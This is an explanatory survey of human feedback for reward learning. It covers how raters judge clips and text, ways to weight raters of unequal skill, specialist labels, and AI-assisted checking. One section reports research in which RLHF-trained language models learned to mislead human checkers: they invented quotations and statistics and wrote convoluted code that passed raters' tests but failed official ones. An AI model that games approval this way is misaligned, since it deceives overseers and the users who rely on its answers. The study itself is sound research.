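Two raters who know the rules perfectly can prefer different clips. One adds up the points in the clips and prefers the first. The other judges by regret and prefers the second, because the best possible total from the start was 44. At β = 1, the first rater picks their preferred clip 88% of the time and the second rater 98%.

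*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether researchers can move people towards one of these ways of judging. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game like this one and practised driving the van. They then compared pairs of clips in one of three kinds of experiment. Each experiment had a control group and two groups that the researchers steered, one towards summed reward and the other towards regret.

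In the first experiment, the screen displayed each clip's summed reward or its regret. Nobody told participants to use the number. After the researchers removed unreliable data, the summed-reward group had 39 people, the regret group 43 and the control group 42, and each person had compared 35 to 50 pairs. The researchers then checked how well each formula predicted the labels, given the true rewards. In both the summed-reward and regret groups, the labels fitted the displayed measure significantly better than the control group's labels did (p < 0.01).

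The second experiment is closer to what a company could do. The researchers taught participants to calculate summed reward or regret, went through a detailed example, and let them practise with feedback. Participants saw no numbers while labelling. Each group had 10 people who judged the same set of pairs, 50 per person. Again the labels moved towards the formula they had learned, with p < 0.01 for both formulas. The researchers also reworded the question to match the training, so the effect may not be due to the lessons alone.

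They then used the matching formula to fit reward models to subsets of the labels, and counted how often the resulting policy was nearly optimal, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play 1.

| Intervention | Labels closer to the formula? | Better policies than the control group's? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing summed reward | Yes | Yes, except with the largest subsets, where they were equal |
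| Showing regret | Yes | Yes, in a similar pattern |
| Training in summed reward | Yes | No |
| Training in regret | Yes | Yes |

Training raters to compare clips by summed reward made their labels fit the algorithm's assumption better, but the policies learned from those labels were comparatively poor. This may be because people who don't follow the formula strictly provide extra information. Someone who has learned to count points will rate a clip that heads for the destination and one that heads away from it as equal, while an untrained person will probably prefer the first, giving the reward model information about direction. If this is right, teaching raters to match a bad assumption can remove the most useful part of their judgement.

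A follow-up tested whether the training carries over to a new task. Participants learned to compare clips in the delivery game and then judged a different grid game with other rewards. Training in summed reward still changed their labels significantly, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult method and then a new game. Regret is also harder to apply in an unfamiliar game because the rater has to work out the best route first.

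In the third experiment, the researchers changed only the question on the screen. This also moved labels towards the intended formula, but the effect was significant only for some formulas in some settings. Since rewording a question takes no training and almost no money, even a small effect could be worthwhile.

Showing raters the true reward or regret, as the experiment did, isn't practical because it requires already having the reward function. But the experiment shows that people use such information when it is relevant to the goal. In the published examples, most of Cao and colleagues' volunteers went against the totals on their screens, perhaps because they had their own idea of how a robot arm should behave. The players of the delivery game, however, had learned that points were the goal.

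### Skill, goals and information

The clearest gains come from telling raters what the designers want. In the left-turn task, workers who saw five explained examples agreed with the researchers more often than those who saw only a description. The instruction that a whirling pole is bad also conveyed what the designers wanted. Experts have this knowledge because they set the task, and they can pass much of it on in a page of instructions. This brings the labels closer to the designers' intention, which is an improvement only if the designers are right about what they want.

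Seeing more of the robot's behavior helps raters separately from expertise, and experts need it too. Kharyal and colleagues found that 50-step clips of the hopping robot were too short to judge, so they used clips of up to 200 steps. If a short clip ends with the robot in mid-air, a professional can't tell any better than a beginner whether it is about to land or fall. Displaying regret in the delivery game helped in a similar way, by giving people information about what would happen after the clip ended.

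There is little evidence that skill in itself improves labels on these benchmarks. The strongest evidence is that a single author beat the average of seven non-experts, but that author also knew the method and may have had a lot of practice. This isn't surprising, since it takes no training to see that a robot has fallen over. Skill should matter more when a rater has to know what the best move would have been. The lessons in regret worked in the delivery game because anyone can find a short route on a small grid, but they would not help a beginner judge a queen sacrifice in chess.

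An experiment could separate the effects of expertise, instructions and clip length by varying them independently. Half the raters would be experts. Half of the experts and half of the non-experts would get full instructions, and the rest would get a one-line description. Half of each of those four groups would see longer clips. Every rater would then count towards all three comparisons.

The spread of scores in the R4 study gives an idea of the size needed. Its hopping agents had a standard deviation of about 240 points around their average of 1,410. With a spread like that, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two groups takes about

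$$2 \times \left(\frac{2.8 \times 240}{141}\right)^2 \approx 45$$

people in each, or 90 in total. Finding out whether full instructions shrink the gap between experts and non-experts is harder, because that means comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. For an effect of the same size, it would take about four times as many people.

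## Combining raters of unequal skill

A crowd usually includes careful raters, careless ones and perhaps someone who knows the task well. A simple majority vote counts them all equally, so three poor raters can outvote a good one. Weighting each vote by the rater's accuracy works better, but researchers must then estimate that accuracy, often without knowing any of the right answers.

### How much each vote should count

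Suppose a rater picks the worse of two segments with probability ε, independently of the other raters, and neither segment is more likely to be the better one beforehand. A vote for segment 1 then multiplies the odds in its favour by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. The factors from several raters multiply, so their logarithms add, and each rater's vote should have the weight

$$w = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

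The side with the larger total weight wins. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. A rater who is wrong 80% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so their vote for one segment counts as evidence for the other.

Suppose three amateurs all disagree with an expert who is right 90% of the time. The expert's weight is ln 9, or 2.20.

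| Amateurs' accuracy | Their combined weight | Chance that they are right when all three oppose the expert | Accuracy of an equal-weight vote of all four | Accuracy of a weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.54 | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| 65% | 1.86 | 42% | 80% | 90% |

At 70% the amateurs outweigh the expert, and at 65% they don't. The break-even point is about 67.5%.

The last two columns cover all pairs, including those on which the amateurs disagree, with ties settled by a coin flip. An equal-weight vote does worse than asking the expert alone. The weighted vote avoids that loss, but the three amateurs add only one percentage point if each is 70% accurate. They add nothing at 65%, because even when all three agree, they can't outvote the expert. It takes nine independent amateurs at 70%, or 17 at 65%, to match the expert on their own.

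### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Identifying the good raters requires the right answers, which in turn depend on knowing who the good raters are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a solution for patient records, which can contain errors even when nobody knows the true value. Their method starts with rough answers, then alternates between improving the estimates of each rater's accuracy and improving the answers.

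Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe a simple version. Each round has three steps:

1. Take the majority answer on every pair.
2. Score each rater by the share of their answers that match it.
3. Vote again, with weights based on those scores.

The new answers then replace the majority answers, and the last two steps can repeat until nothing changes.

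Suppose five raters each judge the same ten pairs of segments. Two of them, A and B, agree with the majority on the first nine pairs. On the tenth, A and B choose the left segment and the other three choose the right one.

| Rater | Matches with the majority | Log-odds weight | Matches after the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 |
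| D | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 |
| E | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 5 of 10 |

In the first vote on the tenth pair, the right-hand segment wins three to two. In the weighted vote, the left-hand segment wins 4.39 to 2.10. The raters' scores change to match the new result, and E now appears to be guessing.

Dawid and Skene's method keeps a probability for each answer instead of a firm verdict. The weights in the example make the left segment 91% likely to be the better one, so A gets credit for 0.91 of a correct answer on that pair and C for 0.09. A rater's new accuracy is the average of these credits:

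$$\text{accuracy}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{rater } k\text{'s answer to pair } n \text{ is right})$$

*SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a fuller version with two accuracies per rater, one for each correct answer. This helps with raters who tend to press the same key. Suppose a rater is correct 95% of the time when the left segment is better, but only 60% of the time when the right segment is better. A vote for left then multiplies the odds that left is better by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and a vote for right multiplies the odds that right is better by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

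### When each rater has given few labels

All ten of A and B's answers matched the result of the weighted vote, so their estimated error rate is zero and their log-odds weight is infinite. Either of them could then overrule any number of other raters on the basis of very few answers. Such a record can easily be luck, since a rater who is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting five out of five pairs right.

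Li and Yu therefore prefer the weight $2p-1$, where $p$ is the rater's estimated accuracy. This weight can never exceed 1. In their simulations it gave the same accuracy as log-odds weights and Dawid and Skene's method, with much less computation. Berend and Kontorovich point out that a rule with bounded weights can't make full use of one very good expert. If an expert is right 99% of the time and three amateurs who are each right 70% of the time disagree with the expert, the amateurs win the vote by 1.2 to 0.98, although the expert would be right in 89% of such disputes.

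Estimating a rater's accuracy precisely takes many labels. For a rater who is right 70% of the time, the standard error is about 10 percentage points after 20 labels with known answers. It is about 4 points after 138, the average number of answers per person in Metcalf and colleagues' crowd study. Reducing it to 2.5 points, this rater's distance from the break-even accuracy in the expert example, takes about 340 labels. The estimates are less certain when the correct answers are unknown.

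The raters also have to be accurate enough for their first vote to be a useful guide. Li and Yu prove an upper bound on the error rate of a single round when everyone labels every pair, but the proof requires an average accuracy of at least 94% with five raters, 76% with 11 and 60% with 50. The method may work below those levels, but the bound is not guaranteed.

Comparing raters with one another also requires them to label some of the same pairs. If mistakes are random and raters are equally good, it is usually better to label new pairs than to repeat old ones. The gain from better weights therefore has to exceed what is lost by labeling fewer new pairs.

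### Sending each question to the right rater

A single error rate can't represent a rater who is better at some comparisons than others. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman let the rationality coefficient β depend on the pair of segments being compared. Each of their four simulated raters has a speciality, where β is close to 1, and outside it β falls along a bell curve. If the two segments come from different specialities, none of the four raters can compare them reliably.

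Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained agents with PEBBLE to balance a pole on a cart and to make the Walker robot walk. For every pair, the program asked either a random rater or the one with the highest β. These are the average final rewards over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Rater | How the program chose pairs | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement between reward models | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
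| Most expert | Disagreement between reward models | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similar segments | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The Walker's reward more than tripled when the most expert rater gave the feedback, a difference of nearly seven standard errors. The cartpole gain from 396 to 756 is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

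Choosing similar segments makes it more likely that both fall within one rater's speciality. This choice may have hurt results on cartpole because the reward model learned little from such pairs.

The program took each rater's β directly from the formula that generated the labels, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say is impossible with real people. Their results therefore show how much perfect knowledge of expertise could help, and a system that has to infer expertise would probably gain less. They also didn't test randomly chosen raters with a reward model that took each label's β into account. That test would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right rater rather than from knowing how much to trust each label.

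### Learning reliability from simulated crowds

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, infer accuracy from how often raters agree. If two raters are right with probabilities $p$ and $r$, and make independent errors, then

$$2\,P(\text{they agree}) - 1 = (2p-1)(2r-1)$$

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of comparisons, while a 90% rater and a 60% rater agree on 58%. With three or more raters, these agreement rates are enough to work out each rater's accuracy, as long as we know whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. Raters who are all right 90% of the time agree as often as raters who are all wrong 90% of the time, so Crowd-PrefRL has to assume that most raters are judging by the intended goal.

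The program collects a label from every rater on every pair and builds a table of the covariances between raters' answers. It then weights each rater's vote by their entry in the table's leading eigenvector, which is roughly the set of weights whose products best reproduce the table. The winning answers train the reward model in the usual way.

Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes: 7, 11 and 15 raters. Most raters had error rates between 15% and 40%. Weighted votes were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of crowds, but usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when raters differed more in skill. In nearly all crowds, the weighted vote was more accurate than the best single rater.

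For the training tests, they picked one crowd of 15 in which weighting cut the error rate by about four points and another in which it made little difference. With the first crowd, weighted labels produced higher returns than majority labels on the Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah robots, but with the second the gain was small. The first crowd's reduction in error is near the top of the usual range, so a typical crowd should benefit less. Each average leaves out the two best and two worst of ten runs.

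In Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raters call single actions right or wrong instead of comparing segments. The agent also receives the ordinary reward, so their feedback is an addition to it. For a rater with error rate ε, the program multiplies the probability of an action by

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\Delta}$$

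where Δ is the number of "right" answers minus the number of "wrong" ones. Each net answer thus adds the log-odds weight. The program alternates between estimating which actions are best and how accurate each rater is, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. After an episode, it asks for feedback on the actions whose quality is most uncertain.

In a small Pacman-like game, agents that assumed feedback was 80% accurate did badly when its true accuracy was 60%, 40% or 20%. Agents that estimated the accuracy did well in every case, though agents that knew the true value did better still. Erskine and colleagues then simulated four raters with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, and trained agents to give insulin to virtual diabetes patients. The table shows the share of training time that blood glucose spent in the healthy range.

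| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 37% | 50% | 54% |
| Adolescent | 46% | 70% | 76% |
| Adult | 61% | 80% | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from having any feedback, and choosing which questions to ask added 5 to 8 points. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing the questions made almost no difference. All of these agents stored a separate value for each combination of situation and action, which isn't feasible for a robot with continuous movements.

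Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid the need for several people to judge the same pair. Their method, TriTrust, compares each rater's answers with the reward model's predictions. It gives every rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$, which replaces β in the Bradley–Terry formula and can be negative:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k\,\Delta R}}$$

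Here $\Delta R$ is the predicted reward of segment 1 minus that of segment 2. The reward model and the trust values learn from the same labels. With $y = 1$ if the rater chose segment 1 and 0 otherwise, each label changes the trust value in proportion to

$$(y - P)\,\Delta R$$

Suppose $\alpha_k$ is 0.5 and segment 1 leads by 2 units, so $P$ is 73%. The push on trust is +0.54 if the rater picks segment 1 and −1.46 if the rater picks segment 2. These pushes balance when the rater agrees with the model 73% of the time. Trust moves towards zero for a rater who guesses. It falls below zero for a rater who usually disagrees with the model, and the formula then reverses that rater's labels. The program also rescales the trust values to between −1 and 1 and reduces the influence of raters whose values are near zero.

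The training tests used PEBBLE with four simulated raters, the fourth of whom tended to prefer the worse segment. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, agents succeeded about 85% of the time with TriTrust, about half as often with the RIME filter, and almost never with plain PEBBLE. On the Cheetah robot, TriTrust scored about 800 and RIME at most 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth rater guessed instead. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME isn't designed for a rater who consistently reverses the labels.

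A reversed rater can be more useful than one who guesses. In Walker, 500 labels from a crowd of two reliable raters and three guessers gave a score of 263. Replacing one guesser with a reversed rater raised it to 533. The average gain over four such comparisons was 98 points, but it had disappeared by 3,000 labels.

A rater who has mixed up the two answer keys would behave like the reversed rater. It is probably more common for a rater to be right on most pairs and wrong on a particular kind, which a single trust value can't represent. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 workshop paper by Czempin and colleagues whose method learns how expertise varies with the situation. The method learns from fixed data and relies on a trusted set of labels to choose the final model.

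### Tests with real crowd labels

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used real labels, but their method doesn't estimate anyone's skill. It ignores who gave each label and trains a transformer with four parts that each predict a reward. (The paper calls these parts "experts", but they are pieces of a neural network.) For every segment, another small network sets the shares $g_1$ to $g_4$, which add up to 1, and the final reward at each step is

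$$r = g_1 r_1 + g_2 r_2 + g_3 r_3 + g_4 r_4$$

Training adjusts all of this to fit the Bradley–Terry formula, with a penalty that stops one part from dominating. One part might learn to reward a stable gait and another to reward speed, instead of a single model averaging the two.

The walking and maze labels came from 100 crowd workers in the Uni-RLHF data, and the robot-arm labels from ten people. The agents learned from fixed archives. These are average scores over five runs per task, with success rates for the robot arm:

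| Tasks | Simple reward model | RIME's filter, adapted to archives | Single transformer | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping | 61 | 67 | 77 | 84 |
| Mazes | 26 | 31 | 49 | 55 |
| Robot arm | 63 | 63 | 73 | 75 |

PrefMoE had the best average in each group, though much of the gain over the simple model came from using a transformer. It did worse than the single transformer at opening a door (75% against 81%), and the simple model was best at closing a window. The paper suggests that people judge these tasks by the same standard, so the four parts have little variety to learn. It offers the same explanation for the medium-sized maze, but its results table shows PrefMoE ahead there, 65 to 60.

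The best evidence that PrefMoE helps with varied raters comes from changing the size of the crowd while keeping the number of labelled pairs the same. With ten workers, PrefMoE and the single transformer did about equally well. With 100, the single transformer did much worse, while PrefMoE's performance hardly changed.

Another test suggests that differences between raters explain only part of PrefMoE's advantage. When the researchers flipped an extra 30% of the labels at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and the single transformer kept 74%. Random flips don't reflect another rater's preferences, so part of the benefit probably comes from averaging several predictions. Comparing PrefMoE with a plain average of four transformers would have helped test this.

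PrefMoE also can't represent a disagreement between two people about the same pair, because the shares depend only on the segment. If half the crowd prefers the faster robot and half the steadier one, PrefMoE has to predict an even split, as any single reward function would.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested several methods that pick informative pairs for raters to compare. The methods did well with error-free scripted labels, but with the crowd's labels from Uni-RLHF, none beat random choice and none predicted the labels well. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the workers had different preferences, while the methods assume a single rater.

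The evidence therefore lacks a test that accounts for individual skill among real raters. Daniels-Koch and Freedman, Chhan and colleagues, Erskine and colleagues, and Hosseini and colleagues all took individual skill into account but simulated their raters, and the two tests with real crowd labels treated the crowd as one source.

### Where the weights go wrong

Weighting can make shared errors worse. The log-odds rule counts three amateurs as three separate pieces of evidence, but if they always make the same mistakes, they provide only as much evidence as one. When an expert with 90% accuracy disagrees with three such amateurs, each with 70% accuracy, the rule selects the amateurs' answer even though the expert is right 79% of the time.

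Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement with the majority makes the problem worse. Suppose an expert and three amateurs judge 100 pairs, 20 of which are misleading. The expert judges every pair correctly, while the amateurs all get the misleading pairs wrong and the rest right. The amateurs always form the majority, so their estimated accuracy is 100% and the expert's is 80%. Repeating the estimation gives the same result. Similarly, a strong chess player among beginners could get the lowest score in the group because only that player recognises a good queen sacrifice.

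In a more extreme case, most of the raters are unreliable. Reversing both the reward function and every trust value leaves all of TriTrust's predictions unchanged, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal rewards for everything and equal trust in every rater, which lets the majority determine which version the method learns. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, it learned the right version every time, but it never did with one reliable rater and three reversed ones.

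A few pairs with known answers would show whether a rater is usually right or usually wrong. A rater who is right 80% of the time has a 94% chance of getting most of five such pairs right, compared with 6% for a rater who is wrong 80% of the time. An expert's time may therefore be better spent writing check questions than adding one more vote to each pair. But the questions have to include misleading pairs. If 5% of pairs are misleading, a random set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none.

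Raters can also look less skilled because their pairs are harder. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's log-odds weight on a pair is β times the reward gap, so it shrinks as the segments get closer in quality. If one person labels early in training and another labels later, when the gaps are smaller, the second will seem less reliable even if both have the same β. Assigning pairs to raters at random within each round avoids part of this problem, and TriTrust accounts for difficulty by including the predicted gap in its formula.

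Finally, a rater with a low or negative weight may have different preferences rather than less skill. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people watching a hopping robot, 11 of whom wanted it to move forward quickly and four of whom wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the larger group had positive weights and the smaller group had negative ones, so the weighted vote counted the four people's labels as votes for the opposite choice. Hosseini and colleagues warn that TriTrust could override valid minority preferences in the same way.

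Agreement within the minority can help distinguish it from a group of careless raters. People who guess agree with one another no more often than chance, while people who judge height well agree on most pairs. In a larger simulated crowd, with 110 people in the majority and 40 in the minority, Chhan and colleagues sorted raters into two groups by their weights and combined the labels within each group. At most about 1% of each group's combined labels were wrong by that group's own standard. Later in training, the robot's faster runs were also its higher ones, so the groups gave the same answers and the method could no longer separate them.

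Raters who share a mistake would form the same kind of cluster as raters who share a preference. Researchers would therefore still have to show the group any missing information and ask again. If the groups still disagree, better estimates of skill won't resolve the disagreement. Designers must then choose between training a separate robot for each group and finding a compromise, a question Chhan and colleagues leave open.

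## Non-expert and expert feedback in training language models

Language models can learn from human comparisons in the same way as simulated robots, except that raters compare two written answers to a request instead of two clips. Judging answers is different because a rater who reads a legal explanation or a computer program may have to look something up, run the code or follow an argument line by line, and because a wrong answer can read better than a right one.

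### How far raters agree about text

Early projects reported how often raters agreed with each other as a rough sign of label quality. The 60% and 73% rates in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey came from two OpenAI teams, Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, hired labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. That corresponds to a κ of about 0.45 if they were choosing between two answers and chose each equally often.

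Experts don't necessarily agree more. The makers of *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, hired subject experts at $250 an hour. Three of them judged whether each answer was correct, and all three gave the same verdict 61% of the time. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so the rate for pairs was

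$$0.61 + \frac{0.39}{3} = 74\%$$

This is close to the InstructGPT labellers' agreement rate, though the tasks were different. Clearer instructions raised the share of unanimous verdicts to 75%, which is equivalent to 83% agreement between pairs of raters. As in the robot tasks, explaining the job better made raters more consistent but not more skilled.

Doctors agree fairly well about whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians checked answers by five language models, and pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of them. These percentages overstate the agreement because some of it would occur by chance. For example, only about 14% of one model's answers were right, and two doctors who called 14% of answers correct at random would agree 76% of the time. After correction for chance, average agreement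 was between 0.56 and 0.66.

They agree less about values and quality. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians tagged clinical choices as promoting a value, violating it or neither, and pairs gave the same tag 59% of the time. *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) had five pathologists rate explanations written by several models. Even for the model they agreed on most, the intraclass correlation was only 0.138. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between the explanations, and the rest comes from the raters and chance. Averaging the scores of $k$ raters raises it to

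$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the value for one rater. Five pathologists reach 0.44, and it would take about 25 to reach 0.8. The explanations may simply have been similar in quality, which lowers the correlation however careful the raters are.

Published agreement figures also depend on how a team cleaned its data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted κ of 0.89 for about 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five judgements of each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. With five raters and two possible answers, at least three always agree, so this procedure would produce perfect agreement even if the raters chose at random. Their scale had six grades of preference, so the effect was smaller, but 0.89 still isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 0.45.

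High agreement may not be the aim. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that a comparison of two texts often has no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different ones. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the InstructGPT team filtered workers by agreement, while a 2022 Anthropic team did not and let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. As with the filter in the left-turn driving test, the right choice depends on whether raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment or their own.

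### When training rewards approval

A model trained on raters' approval might learn to sound right rather than be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people check a model's answers from before and after such training.

One task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task was programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were checking.

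For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One imitated earlier human judgements of the same kind of answer, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. In a pilot study, students had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

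| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31%, 46% | 30%, 48% |

The share of answers that raters approved of rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

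In both reading experiments, the approval rate for wrong answers rose from below one half before training to above one half afterwards. If all wrong answers are equally convincing and raters judge independently, a majority vote would therefore go from rejecting most wrong answers to approving most of them. With 11 raters, the majority would approve about 27% of wrong answers when the individual approval rate is 41%, and about 85% when it is 65%.

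The raters made as much effort with the trained models as with the earlier versions. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained models' answers were harder to fault. The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics that sounded relevant, and it argued consistently for one answer, while the earlier version sometimes began with one answer and then defended the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version's, but passed every test the rater wrote.

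When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

The raters had about three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Even before training, they got more than 40% of the verdicts on the reading task wrong, when guessing would get 50% wrong. The models were also small by today's standards. Raters within each task had similar skills, so the results don't show how specialists or people with more time would have done. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong reported bugs in the training set-up, so the size of the effect is in doubt until someone replicates the experiment.

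### Labels from specialists

If ordinary raters miss errors, one remedy is to hire people who know the subject. A clean test would have specialists and crowd workers label the same pairs of answers, then train a separate model on each group's labels. HelpSteer3-Preference allows only a rougher comparison. Its raters for science and mathematics had relevant degrees, its raters for code had worked as software engineers, and its raters for other languages were fluent in them. A fourth group handled general requests and had to meet lower requirements.

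Wang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each group's labels. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one on two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Labels | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, all | JudgeBench, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77% | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78% | 69% | 69% | 67% |
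| Code | 8,857 | 74% | 66% | 72% | 55% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 82% | 67% | 69% | 60% |

The software engineers' labels produced the worst judge of code on JudgeBench, but that doesn't mean engineers judge code badly. They were asked to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests check only correctness. JudgeBench also has only 42 coding pairs, so the gap between 60% and 55% is a difference of two pairs.

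The science specialists' labels did about as well overall as nearly four times as many general labels. This could mean that each specialist label is more useful, but the two groups also judged different requests, and there may have been far more general labels than the reward model needed.

Specialist labels didn't stop reward models from favouring longer answers. A reward model trained on the general, science and code labels together preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, it chose correctly only 60% of the time. For the model trained on other languages, the figures were 85% and 78%.

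The team then used some of these reward models to train Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Arena Hard and WildBench measure how well the resulting model answers difficult requests.

| Reward model used in training | Its RM-Bench score | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Other languages | 82.4% | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| The team's earlier reward model | 70.7% | 80.7 | 58.9 |
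| General, science and code | 79.9% | 87.0 | 60.0 |

All three reward models improved Llama, but the one with the best RM-Bench score improved it least, possibly because language models grade both final tests and may share a bias toward long, well-formatted answers. Whatever the reason, a dataset can have high rater agreement, or produce an accurate reward model, without leading to the best final model.

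### Sending only the hard cases to people

Specialists cost less if they judge only the pairs that a machine finds difficult. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a procedure that resembles RIME's filter for suspect labels, with people added:

1. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, labels every pair of answers.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. It reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people.
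4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the machine labels that looked most reliable. The program then repeats the last two steps.

The team tested this procedure on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 comparisons of an assistant's answers, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o matched the human preference 74.7% of the time. A reward model trained by the procedure, with human labels on 6% of the data, matched it 89.6% of the time. On TL;DR, the match rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the data.

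People labelled only 6% of the dataset, which is less surprising given that Xu and colleagues ran the procedure on a quarter of it. In that quarter, people labelled 24% of the pairs, nearly as many as GPT-4o got wrong. The finished reward model then labelled the rest of the data.

The gains in the final language models were smaller. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, judged each trained model's answer better than the starting model's.

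| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labeling clearly helped more on doubtful pairs than on random ones, at least on HH-RLHF. It is less certain that the mixture beats a full set of human labels. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 points would require about 6,700 comparisons per model if the two models were tested on separate prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute the mixture's advantage to noise in fully human datasets, which their procedure partly removes.

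The human labels for the doubtful pairs seem to have come from the existing datasets rather than being newly collected. The experiment therefore shows where human labels are most useful, but not whether an expert would judge those pairs better than the original raters did. Crowd raters may well be least reliable on the pairs that a reward model is uncertain about.

### Raters with an AI assistant

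People can also judge difficult answers with help from an AI system. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, single raters 75.1%, and a majority of raters 80.6%.

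The AI system was much less reliable when its own confidence was low. On the 280 least confident sentences it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (The team chose the cut-off on the same sentences, which flatters the result slightly.)

Jain and colleagues then showed different parts of the fact-checker's work to different groups of raters. On the 280 hard sentences, only showing search results and quotations from websites, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was significantly better than no help. It raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. With this help and a majority vote on the hard sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

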